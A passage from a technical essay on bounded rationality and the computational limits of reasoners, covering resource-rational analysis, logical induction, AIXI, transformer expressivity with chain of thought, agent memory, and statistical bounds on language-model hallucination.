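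Psychologists have used the same trade-off to explain human reasoning. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the problem that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. They narrow the field by assuming that people make good use of limited resources. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, defines the resource-rational heuristic as

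h* = argmax (E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used]), over all heuristics h that the brain can run.

Apart from its explicit penalty for computation, resource-rational analysis is Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality applied to the brain. Lieder applied the method's five steps to anchoring.

1. State the problem that the mind has to solve. Here it is to estimate a quantity, such as the length of a river, from what the person knows.
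2. Propose a class of methods the brain might use, with their costs. Lieder assumed that people start from a number already in mind and adjust it repeatedly. Each adjustment takes time, and the remaining error has a cost as well.
3. Find the method with the best trade-off, which here means the number of adjustments that minimises the combined cost of time and error.
4. Compare the predictions with what people do.
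5. If they disagree, revise the problem or the assumed limits and try again. Stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

A simplified version shows why step 3 leaves a bias. Suppose the river is 2,000 kilometres long, each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap, each kilometre of error costs one cent, and each adjustment costs 20 cents. When the gap is g kilometres, the next adjustment saves g/5 cents, so it pays only while the gap exceeds 100 kilometres. Someone who starts from 500 stops after 13 adjustments at about 1,918. Someone who starts from 5,000 stops after 16 at about 2,084. Both have stopped at the most efficient point, yet the person with the higher anchor gives the higher estimate. If each adjustment costs 40 cents, the difference between the two estimates roughly doubles. (In Lieder's model the adjustments are random, so nobody needs to know the size of the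 gap.)

Lieder's simulations reproduced the reported effects of time pressure, alcohol, knowledge and several other factors on anchoring. The model also predicted that anchoring would get stronger as the penalty for taking time rose, and weaker as the penalty for errors rose. Two experiments confirmed this, both for anchors the experimenters provided and for anchors people came up with themselves. These experiments are better evidence than the simulations because they varied the penalties directly.

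In later work, Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best heuristics. In one experiment, people chose between bets with a top payoff of $0.25, and looking at a payoff cost the equivalent of $0.01. The computer found a heuristic for this task, which was to look only at what each bet paid in the most likely outcome and take the first bet that paid at least about $0.16. This is satisficing, with an aspiration level that follows from the costs. People used the heuristic very often in environments where it was the best.

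### Charging for departures from a default

Resource-rational analysis needs a detailed account of how an agent thinks. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, proposed a more abstract cost, based on how far the agent moves from a default policy, meaning the probabilities with which it would choose each option without deliberating. If Q(x) is the default probability of option x and P(x) is its probability after deliberation, the agent chooses P to maximise

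Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much P differs from Q. It is zero when they are the same. The number β sets the penalty for deliberation, and a higher β makes the penalty smaller.

Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithm from a simple search, in which the agent draws options at random until it hits a target. If the target contains one option in eight, the agent needs eight draws on average. They require that narrowing the options in stages cost the same in total as narrowing them in one step. Halving the options three times leaves one in eight, so narrowing to one in eight must cost three times as much as narrowing to one in two. Only a logarithm meets this requirement.

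The best P(x) is proportional to Q(x)e^(βU(x)), a form that also appears in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018). Suppose two options have utilities 1 and 0, and the default gives them equal chances. The agent chooses the better option with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 0.50 when β = 0, 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.95 when β = 3. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes perfectly rational. A bad default slows this down. If the default gives the worse option probability 0.9, the agent chooses the better one with probability 0.69 at β = 3.

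The agent doesn't always take the better option because the added penalty for computation would outweigh the gain in utility. With equal defaults and β = 3, always taking it would bring a utility of 1 and a penalty of 0.23, leaving 0.77. Taking it 95% of the time brings a utility of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.17, leaving about 0.79.

An agent can choose options with these probabilities without comparing them all. It draws an option from the default and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the option's utility falls below an aspiration level. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that the amount of searching depended on β and on how common good options were, but not on the total number of options.

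However, the divergence may have little to do with the work involved. For a given β, the theory assigns the same penalty to moving from even odds to certainty about whether a 200-digit number is prime as it does to making the same move about whether 7 is prime. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single parameter can sum up all the agent's limits. To describe both problems correctly, β would have to change from one to the other, and the theory doesn't supply the new value.

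### Can costs excuse anything?

Suppose a man pays €200 a year too much for electricity because he has never compared tariffs. His behaviour is optimal if avoiding the time and annoyance of comparing them is worth more than €200 to him; otherwise it looks careless. As with the choice of machine in bounded optimality, an observer who is free to choose that value can justify almost anything he does. Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximises.

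Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional view that free information can never hurt, so nobody should turn it down. The traditional reply to cases where someone does turn it down is that the information must have had a hidden cost. That may be true in a given case, but without a way to measure the cost, no evidence could count against the principle.

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, accepts that such verdicts are conditional. If certain outcomes are good for an agent and it has certain limits, then a certain way of proceeding is the best it can do. The conclusion usually follows mathematically, so any dispute is about whether the conditions are true.

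Lieder's method requires researchers to base the limits they assume on what is already known about the mind. Once they have made reasonable attempts to get the limits right, they may end the analysis even if people still fall well short of the model. Researchers using the theory can therefore conclude that people are at fault. In the experiments with bets, Lieder estimated that people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

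This reply is good when researchers fix the costs before they observe the behaviour, or change the costs and predict the effect, as in the anchoring experiments. It is weaker when they estimate the costs from the behaviour they want to explain. The fifth step also lets them revise the assumed limits after a failed prediction, so they need to test the revised model on new data.

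## Theory: agents that have not worked out everything they could know

To judge whether a computation is worth doing, an agent has to assign probabilities to the answers the computation might give. But ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to any answer that follows from what the agent knows, even if the agent has not yet worked it out.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can take 0.6 for certain or a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. If nobody can predict the digit, it seems to be worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take the 0.6. But the standard theory of rational choice only prescribes calculating the digit and taking whichever option pays more, and the calculation is probably far beyond any real computer.

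A basic rule of probability is a problem for agents with limited computation because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The rule is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the same axioms as 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeys the rule must be equally sure of both. If the claim is false, the agent must give it a probability of zero.

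The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a finite reasoner. A bookmaker who has done a calculation can sell a losing bet on its result to anyone who hasn't, so only an omniscient reasoner could meet the standard.

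### AIXI, the ideal without limits

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of an agent that faces an unknown world with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world. Each program takes in the agent's actions and puts out its observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that don't reproduce its history so far and gives each of the rest a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. If it has one decision left, it chooses

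a* = argmax Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) r_q(a), over all actions a,

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q, and r_q(a) is the reward that program q gives for action a. If it has more decisions ahead, it also works through every possible sequence of later actions and observations.

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight. It gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer one gives 0 for left and 3 for right. Left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI goes left. AIXI is unsure which program describes its world, but it always knows what each program would do, so it is logically omniscient.

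No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. Running it would require working out the output of every program, including programs that run for ever without producing any, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all such programs.

Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It chooses among programs that have at most l bits and take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to expect. AIXItl first searches for proofs, up to some length, that a program never overestimates its reward. At each decision, it runs every program that has such a proof and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate. It therefore does at least as well as the best of these programs.

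To match agents with small computing budgets, AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps per decision, on top of the search for proofs. If l is 100 bits, which allows programs about twelve characters long, and each program runs for a microsecond, one decision takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

### Doing well in every world

AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the world is drawn at random from AIXI's own weighted list of programs, but this is nearly true by definition. A more demanding standard is that an agent eventually does well in every world it might face.

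Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked this about all deterministic, computable worlds. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these worlds, the gap between the value of its future rewards and the best value it could still obtain shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap averaged over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

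They proved that no agent is strongly optimal, even with unlimited computing power, if a computer can work out how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent can press "up", which always gives a reward of ½, or "down", which gives nothing, and each reward counts 1% less than the one before. An agent that presses "down" 29 times in a row loses about a quarter of the value of its future, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop doing this. A second world is identical except that, after the agent has stopped, 29 presses of "down" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". Starting those presses would be worth about 0.75, but the agent never completes them, so it gets at most ½. It has seen the same things in both worlds, so more thinking can't help it tell them apart.

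If the agent discounts at a constant rate, a weakly optimal agent exists, but no computer can run it. For any program that chooses its actions deterministically, Lattimore and Hutter construct a world that runs a copy of the program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program chooses, so the program always gets 0 when it could have had 1. The proof doesn't cover agents that choose at random. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI isn't weakly optimal either, because it eventually stops exploring.

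Asymptotic optimality also does not penalize irreversible mistakes. An agent that mistakenly enters a state it can't escape counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy could do better from there.

### A reasoner smaller than its world

A world that runs a copy of the agent must be bigger than the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that every real agent is part of a world bigger than itself. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include her head and the model inside it, so she can't store even one fully detailed hypothesis about her world, while AIXI considers all of them.

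Standard results about learning often assume that the truth is one of the learner's hypotheses. Without this assumption, a Bayesian learner still predicts almost as well as the best of its hypotheses, but its beliefs may swing back and forth forever and its estimates of averages may be badly wrong.

The same problem prevents an agent from handling unproved mathematics by simply starting with a computable set of probabilities and updating them whenever a proof arrives. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no such set fits all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the agent's beliefs therefore swing wildly as it learns more true mathematics.

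### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues' solution keeps the idea of the Dutch book but limits the bookmaker's computing time. It has four parts.

1. **Prices.** Each day, the reasoner sets prices on mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.
2. **Proofs.** A separate, slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, produces a growing list of theorems.
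3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. On day n, its computing time may not exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵.
4. **The criterion.** A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. "Possible" here means not yet ruled out by simple logic from the theorems proved so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

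If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader that buys one share a day is guaranteed a 50-cent profit on each share once the theorem appears, so the reasoner fails.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If a proof later shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if no proof ever shows which sentence is true.

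Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all the time-limited traders, gives them budgets and combines them into one large trader, in which traders further down the list count for less. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gains are therefore at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so no single trader can.

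Suitable prices exist because the traders' orders must change gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might state that its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would make money whatever the price was. But a trader whose orders change gradually from buying to selling must do neither at some price.

Suppose that each day the market prices a new claim that some remote digit of π is a 7, and that neither the traders nor the market's own algorithm can predict these digits better than chance. If the price keeps returning to 15 cents, a trader can sell and pay out 10 cents on average, gaining 5 cents a share. If it keeps returning to 5 cents, a trader can profit by buying. Under the criterion, the price must therefore approach 10 cents, as one would expect. Nobody has proved that remote digits are this hard to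 predict, but they appear to be.

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They derive ten of these from the other two, which are that a computer can run the reasoner and that no efficient trader can exploit it. One of the ten is that the beliefs a logical inductor approaches in the limit are logically consistent. Its prices also converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

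Garrabrant and colleagues, however, call the algorithm itself "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. They also proved that no computable formula can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay within a chosen margin of $1. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible.

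Logical induction also puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do. Its criterion is a minimum standard that a reasoner may exceed by any amount, so nobody can use it to show that a system will be unable to break a certain code by next year. The theory doesn't give a useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs, either. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for their algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and possible prices. The proof about convergence times makes some of this uncertainty unavoidable, but it only rules out a single formula for all provable sentences, and useful estimates may exist for narrower classes.

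### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical induction produces probabilities, but using them to make decisions is harder than it looks. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. If it takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in formal logic, because the "if" part is false. Finding a proof that the $5 is better would therefore make the agent take the $5, which would make the proof's conclusion true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that such a proof then exists, so an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

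Oesterheld and colleagues avoid asking what an untried option would have paid. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option, estimates its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

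- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the total shortfall of the rewards against the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose each decision is between a certain payment x, which varies, and a reward equal to a new remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises x. It always delivers x, so the agent can't keep estimating less than that. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It earns about 0.5 on average when tested, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.49. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5,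 and its rewards must match them on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by learning to nearly always choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and the certain payment when x is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from its account and adds the reward received. A hypothesis that predicts 0.8 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.3 each time it wins, so its balance soon becomes too low to win. Every account also receives a small allowance so that no hypothesis is shut out permanently. AIXItl requires a proof that a program does not overstate its reward, whereas this agent needs only a record of each hypothesis's results.

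To meet the standard, the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the extra time can grow as slowly as the designer likes, but that under mild conditions an agent with the same time limit as its hypotheses can't meet the standard.

### Worlds that predict the agent

In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, option A gives a guaranteed reward of ½, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same decision and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know what it was going to choose. If it were going to choose A, B would give the larger reward, so it should choose B, but if it were going to choose B, A would give the larger reward, so it should choose A. Either choice contradicts itself, so no deterministic agent can satisfy the standard theory here.

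A boundedly rational inductive agent has no such difficulty. Option B yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, while option A always yields the ½ promised by the hypothesis that recommends it. The agent therefore learns to choose A almost every time. For the same reason, it would learn to take the $10 note.

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a small, visible sum behind. Many philosophers think the agent should take both, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty by the time the agent chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent also learns to leave the small sum here, because it learns only from what it receives and it receives more when it does so.

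Other players also try to predict the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two boundedly rational inductive agents can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about its current reward. However, they can also settle into almost any other pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself, so the theory doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

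### What the limit says about today

If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor. A boundedly rational inductive agent can likewise make its first million decisions badly. Neither theory therefore guarantees that an agent that has to choose between the digit and the 0.6 this afternoon will choose sensibly. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality applies to a program's whole performance from the start, but finding the best program is usually much harder than building one of these learners.

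Guarantees in the limit are useful for rejecting designs. If an agent would forever price unpredictable decimal digits at 15 cents, it has a fault that more time won't fix. The impossibility proofs also apply now. No deterministic program does well in every computable world, so anyone who promises good performance has to say in which worlds.

A particular algorithm may offer a more usable guarantee than the general theory does. In Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance it has given the hypotheses. In their example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) at decision n, so the total is about 12.3 after 1,000 decisions. The agent's estimates over those decisions are therefore at most about 0.012 too high on average.

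Finding good advice can take far longer. Suppose hypothesis 1 promises and always delivers 0.5, hypothesis 10 promises and would always deliver 0.9, and the others promise nothing. Hypothesis 10 can't win until its account exceeds 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ decisions, or roughly 90 million years at a million decisions a second. The agent would have followed hypothesis 10 from the first decision if the designer had put it first on the list, but the designer would have had to know that it was good.

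## Proofs: what limited computation and data rule out for language models

The theories so far apply to agents of almost any design, so they reveal little about what a particular system will fail to do. Most language models share a design called the transformer, and researchers have proved more specific limits from its structure and training method.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines a token's numbers with those of the tokens before it. A longer text takes more arithmetic, but much of it can happen in parallel. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is, and it limits how many operations can follow one another before the model produces the next token.

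A model's fixed number of layers matters when each step of a task depends on the one before. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, rearranges the cups 1,000 times and asks where the ball is. A person follows the ball through one rearrangement at a time. A model could instead combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about 10 rounds. A million rearrangements would take about 20. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), researchers widely conjecture that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. Even if they are right, a 50-layer model might still handle every list that fits in its context window.

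Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) summarise the earlier proofs in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, a class called TC⁰. If standard conjectures hold, such a transformer cannot work out whether a car can get from one point to another in an arbitrarily large network of one-way streets. The proofs hold even for ideal weights, so better training would not remove the limit.

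### What intermediate steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal then asked what changes if the model writes some tokens before it answers. In the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after each rearrangement. Each new token then depends only on the last position and the next rearrangement, and the written text serves as memory. How much this helps depends on how many tokens the model may write for an input of n tokens.

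| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000) | Slightly more at best, and still not the one-way streets |
| In proportion to n | Anything that can be solved by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

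To prove that the extra tokens help, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, so a computation of t steps takes t tokens. To read a square of the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the last token that recorded a write to that square. An ordinary computer can run a transformer that generates t tokens from an input of length n in time of order t² + n², apart from logarithmic factors. With a polynomial number of tokens, a transformer can therefore solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

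The construction uses an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified version of the standard design, and arithmetic whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. Still, an operator who caps an agent's tokens may leave it unable to solve some problems at all, as well as less accurate on others.

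Guo (2026) claims a much tighter limit in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*. Guo argues that a model's layers and width fix a depth of reasoning beyond which accuracy collapses, however the model is trained, and puts this depth at between 19 and 31 across twelve transformer designs. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions there is no such ceiling, because a model with the right weights can carry out any number of steps. If Guo is right, the ceiling must come from a difference between real models and theirs, such as less precise attention. A claim this strong needs independent tests before anyone designs an agent around it.

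### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model must fail at any task that takes more computation than the model performs. They estimate that the model performs about N² × d operations for a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, regardless of its content. On their computer, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, performed 109,243,372,873 operations for every 17-token prompt.

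They conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" in response to a prompt of N tokens that contains a task with complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N. They count an answer that is right by accident as a hallucination. Their proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which implies that computers with enough extra time can solve problems that they can't solve with less.

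Sikka and Sikka add that agents can't reliably check one another's work on such tasks. For example, if one agent claims to have found the shortest round trip through 20 cities, another agent would have to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare it with every alternative.

The argument works for a model that must produce its answer in a single pass, because nothing can complete a computation in fewer operations than it requires. But the time-hierarchy theorem shows only that some problems need the extra time, not that a given task does. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. If the prompt contains both matrices, its length N is at least 2n² tokens. By their own count, the model then performs at least N² operations, which is at least 4n⁴ and therefore more than the n³ needed.

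The 20-city example has a similar weakness. A well-known method from the 1960s finds the shortest route between n cities in about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, that is about 400 million steps, far less than the small model's work on 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka's count of the routes excludes such shortcuts, but a real agent can use them. Even this method becomes impractical with more cities, since 100 cities would take about 10³⁴ steps.

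Agents also take many steps, and every token they write adds computation. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps reasoning models, partly because the basic operation behind each token stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works within that limit by breaking a long computation into easy steps. Sikka and Sikka also object that token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks, which is often true. A model can write out the 1,000 multiplications needed to multiply two 10 × 10 matrices, but two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices take a billion, far more than fit in a context window of a million tokens.

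Instead of writing out the matrix multiplication itself, an agent with tools can generate a ten-line program that does it, and the harness can run the program on an ordinary processor. N² × d doesn't include that processor's work. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that composite systems may mitigate the limits, and that several models working together can do more than one model can. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem about every agent built on a language model. Tools have limits too, since no computer can list every possible string of 100 letters.

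Many tasks don't require solving the hardest version of a problem. A delivery company wants a short route and rarely needs proof that it is the shortest. Checking that a 20-city route is under 500 kilometres takes 20 additions. An agent that can't solve a problem also doesn't have to make up an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats "I don't know" as a valid reply to a request to decrypt a securely encrypted message.

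### Memory outside the context window

Merrill and Sabharwal let the text grow as long as the computation requires, but a real context window has a maximum size. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) fixes the size of the window and compares what different harnesses can do with it. The last column of the table gives the work needed for k tasks when each task uses the results of all the earlier ones.

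| System | Equivalent machine | Work for k linked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a fixed context window | Finite-state machine | Impossible once k is large enough |
| An agent that splits tasks into subtasks | Pushdown automaton | Order 2ᵏ |
| The same agent, able to look up its earlier results | Turing machine | Order k² log k |

The proof for the first row uses the fact that only finitely many texts fit in the window. Viriyasuthee also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same text. The model therefore behaves like a machine with a finite number of states, which can't, for example, check whether the brackets in a formula match if they may be nested to any depth.

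An agent that splits tasks into subtasks can do this. It sets a task aside, finishes the subtask, then returns to where it was. Its memory works like a stack of plates, where only the top one is accessible. A pushdown automaton is a machine with this kind of memory. ReAct, a common design in which the agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, belongs in this row.

To reach the third row, the agent needs a store that can grow without limit and keeps track of where each result belongs. The agent can then use it as a Turing machine's tape. Searching a fixed collection of documents isn't enough, because queries of limited length can return only finitely many different results.

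The efficiency result is easier to apply. Suppose a project has 20 tasks, each task depends on all the earlier ones, and the agent has room for only short results. Without a record, the agent has to redo earlier tasks every time it needs their results. The first task takes 1 operation, the second takes 2, the third 4, and the twentieth 524,288. With a record, the agent does each task once and looks up earlier results 190 times.

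The labels in the middle column matter less in practice, because every physical computer has finite memory and is therefore a finite-state machine too. Even a window of 1,000 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens in each position, can hold any of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. A better reason for an operator to give the agent a searchable record of its results is that the agent won't have to repeat its work.

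### Counting the model calls

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out how many model calls such a record saves on one problem, the bit-reversal graph. This graph has two chains of n steps, where n is a power of two. Each step needs the result of the step before it, and each step of the second chain also needs one result from the first. The second chain uses the first chain's results in a scrambled order, found by writing each position in binary and reversing the digits. With eight steps, position 1 is 001 in binary, which becomes 100, or 4. The full order is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7.

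Let C be the number of results that fit in the context window and S the number that the harness can store outside it. If each model call performs one step, the smallest possible number of calls satisfies

(1/32) × (n²/(C + S) + n) ≤ calls ≤ 4 × (n²/(C + S) + n),

provided that C is at least 3 and C + S is at least 4. The number of calls is therefore of order n²/(C + S) + n.

The proof divides the second chain into stretches whose length is proportional to C + S. Each stretch requires results from throughout the first chain, and the agent has kept too few of them, so for each stretch it must repeat at least n/4 steps of the first chain. The number of stretches is proportional to n/(C + S), so the total number of repeated steps is at least proportional to n²/(C + S).

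Suppose n = 65,536 and C = 16. If the harness can store the whole first chain, the agent never repeats a step and needs 131,071 calls. If the harness can store nothing, n²/(C + S) + n is about 268.5 million, so the agent needs between 8.4 million and 1.07 billion calls, at least 64 times as many. The lower bound is much less useful for shorter chains. With n = 1,024 and the same window, it shows only that an agent without storage needs at least 2,080 calls, compared with 2,047 for an agent that stores everything.

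The bound also assumes that each call performs a single step, but a capable model can perform many in one call. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 70 chains of 16 maths problems in which each problem used an earlier answer.

| Method | Correct final answers | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain in one call | 65 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, resending the full history | 67 of 70 | 35,124 |
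| One problem per call, sending only the answers needed and checking each step | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The single call used the fewest tokens but made the most mistakes, though the differences in accuracy are small for 70 chains.

Checking uses calls as well, so an agent shouldn't necessarily check every step. Suppose it checks after every k steps and, if the check fails, repeats those k steps. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and a perfect check costs as much as c calls, the expected cost of n steps is

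(n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ.

For 16 steps with ε = 0.049 and c = 1, the cost is about 34 if the agent checks every step, 24 if it checks every four, and 38 if it checks only at the end. Frequent checks waste money on correct work, while an error found late means repeating many steps. GPT-6 Astra's measured cost with a check every four steps was 24.2, close to the formula's result, even though the formula is based on a constant error rate and the model's varied sharply from step to step.

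### Facts that appear once

If an agent doesn't have a fact, more computation won't supply it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their theorem, which extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), explains where such errors come from. It applies to base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to become assistants. A base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

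The reasoning starts with an estimate due to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 100 times, and 20 of them belong to people who appear only once. Then about 20% of any further mentions would probably concern people who haven't appeared yet. A model trained on the text can't work out their birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

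The model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but base training discourages this because it rewards the model for matching the probabilities in the text, which usually gives a date. A model that matches these probabilities well is called calibrated, and it produces dates for unfamiliar people too.

In full, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln m)/√m − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, m is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. It assumes the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text to make more errors.

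For birthdays, w is 364. With s = 0.2, a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. With 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees no minimum.

The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable for a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, so δ would be large and the bound would not apply. Developers can also train a model to abstain. However, nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". On those tests, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.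 If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 9, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure.

Search helps in a different way, by supplying the missing fact. An agent with a search tool can find a birthday that appeared once or never in its training text, if a page it can reach gives the date. If the search finds nothing, the agent must again choose between guessing and abstaining, and the same scoring rules favour a guess.

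Search doesn't fix some errors, such as miscounting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D, so intermediate steps can fix this kind of mistake.

### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

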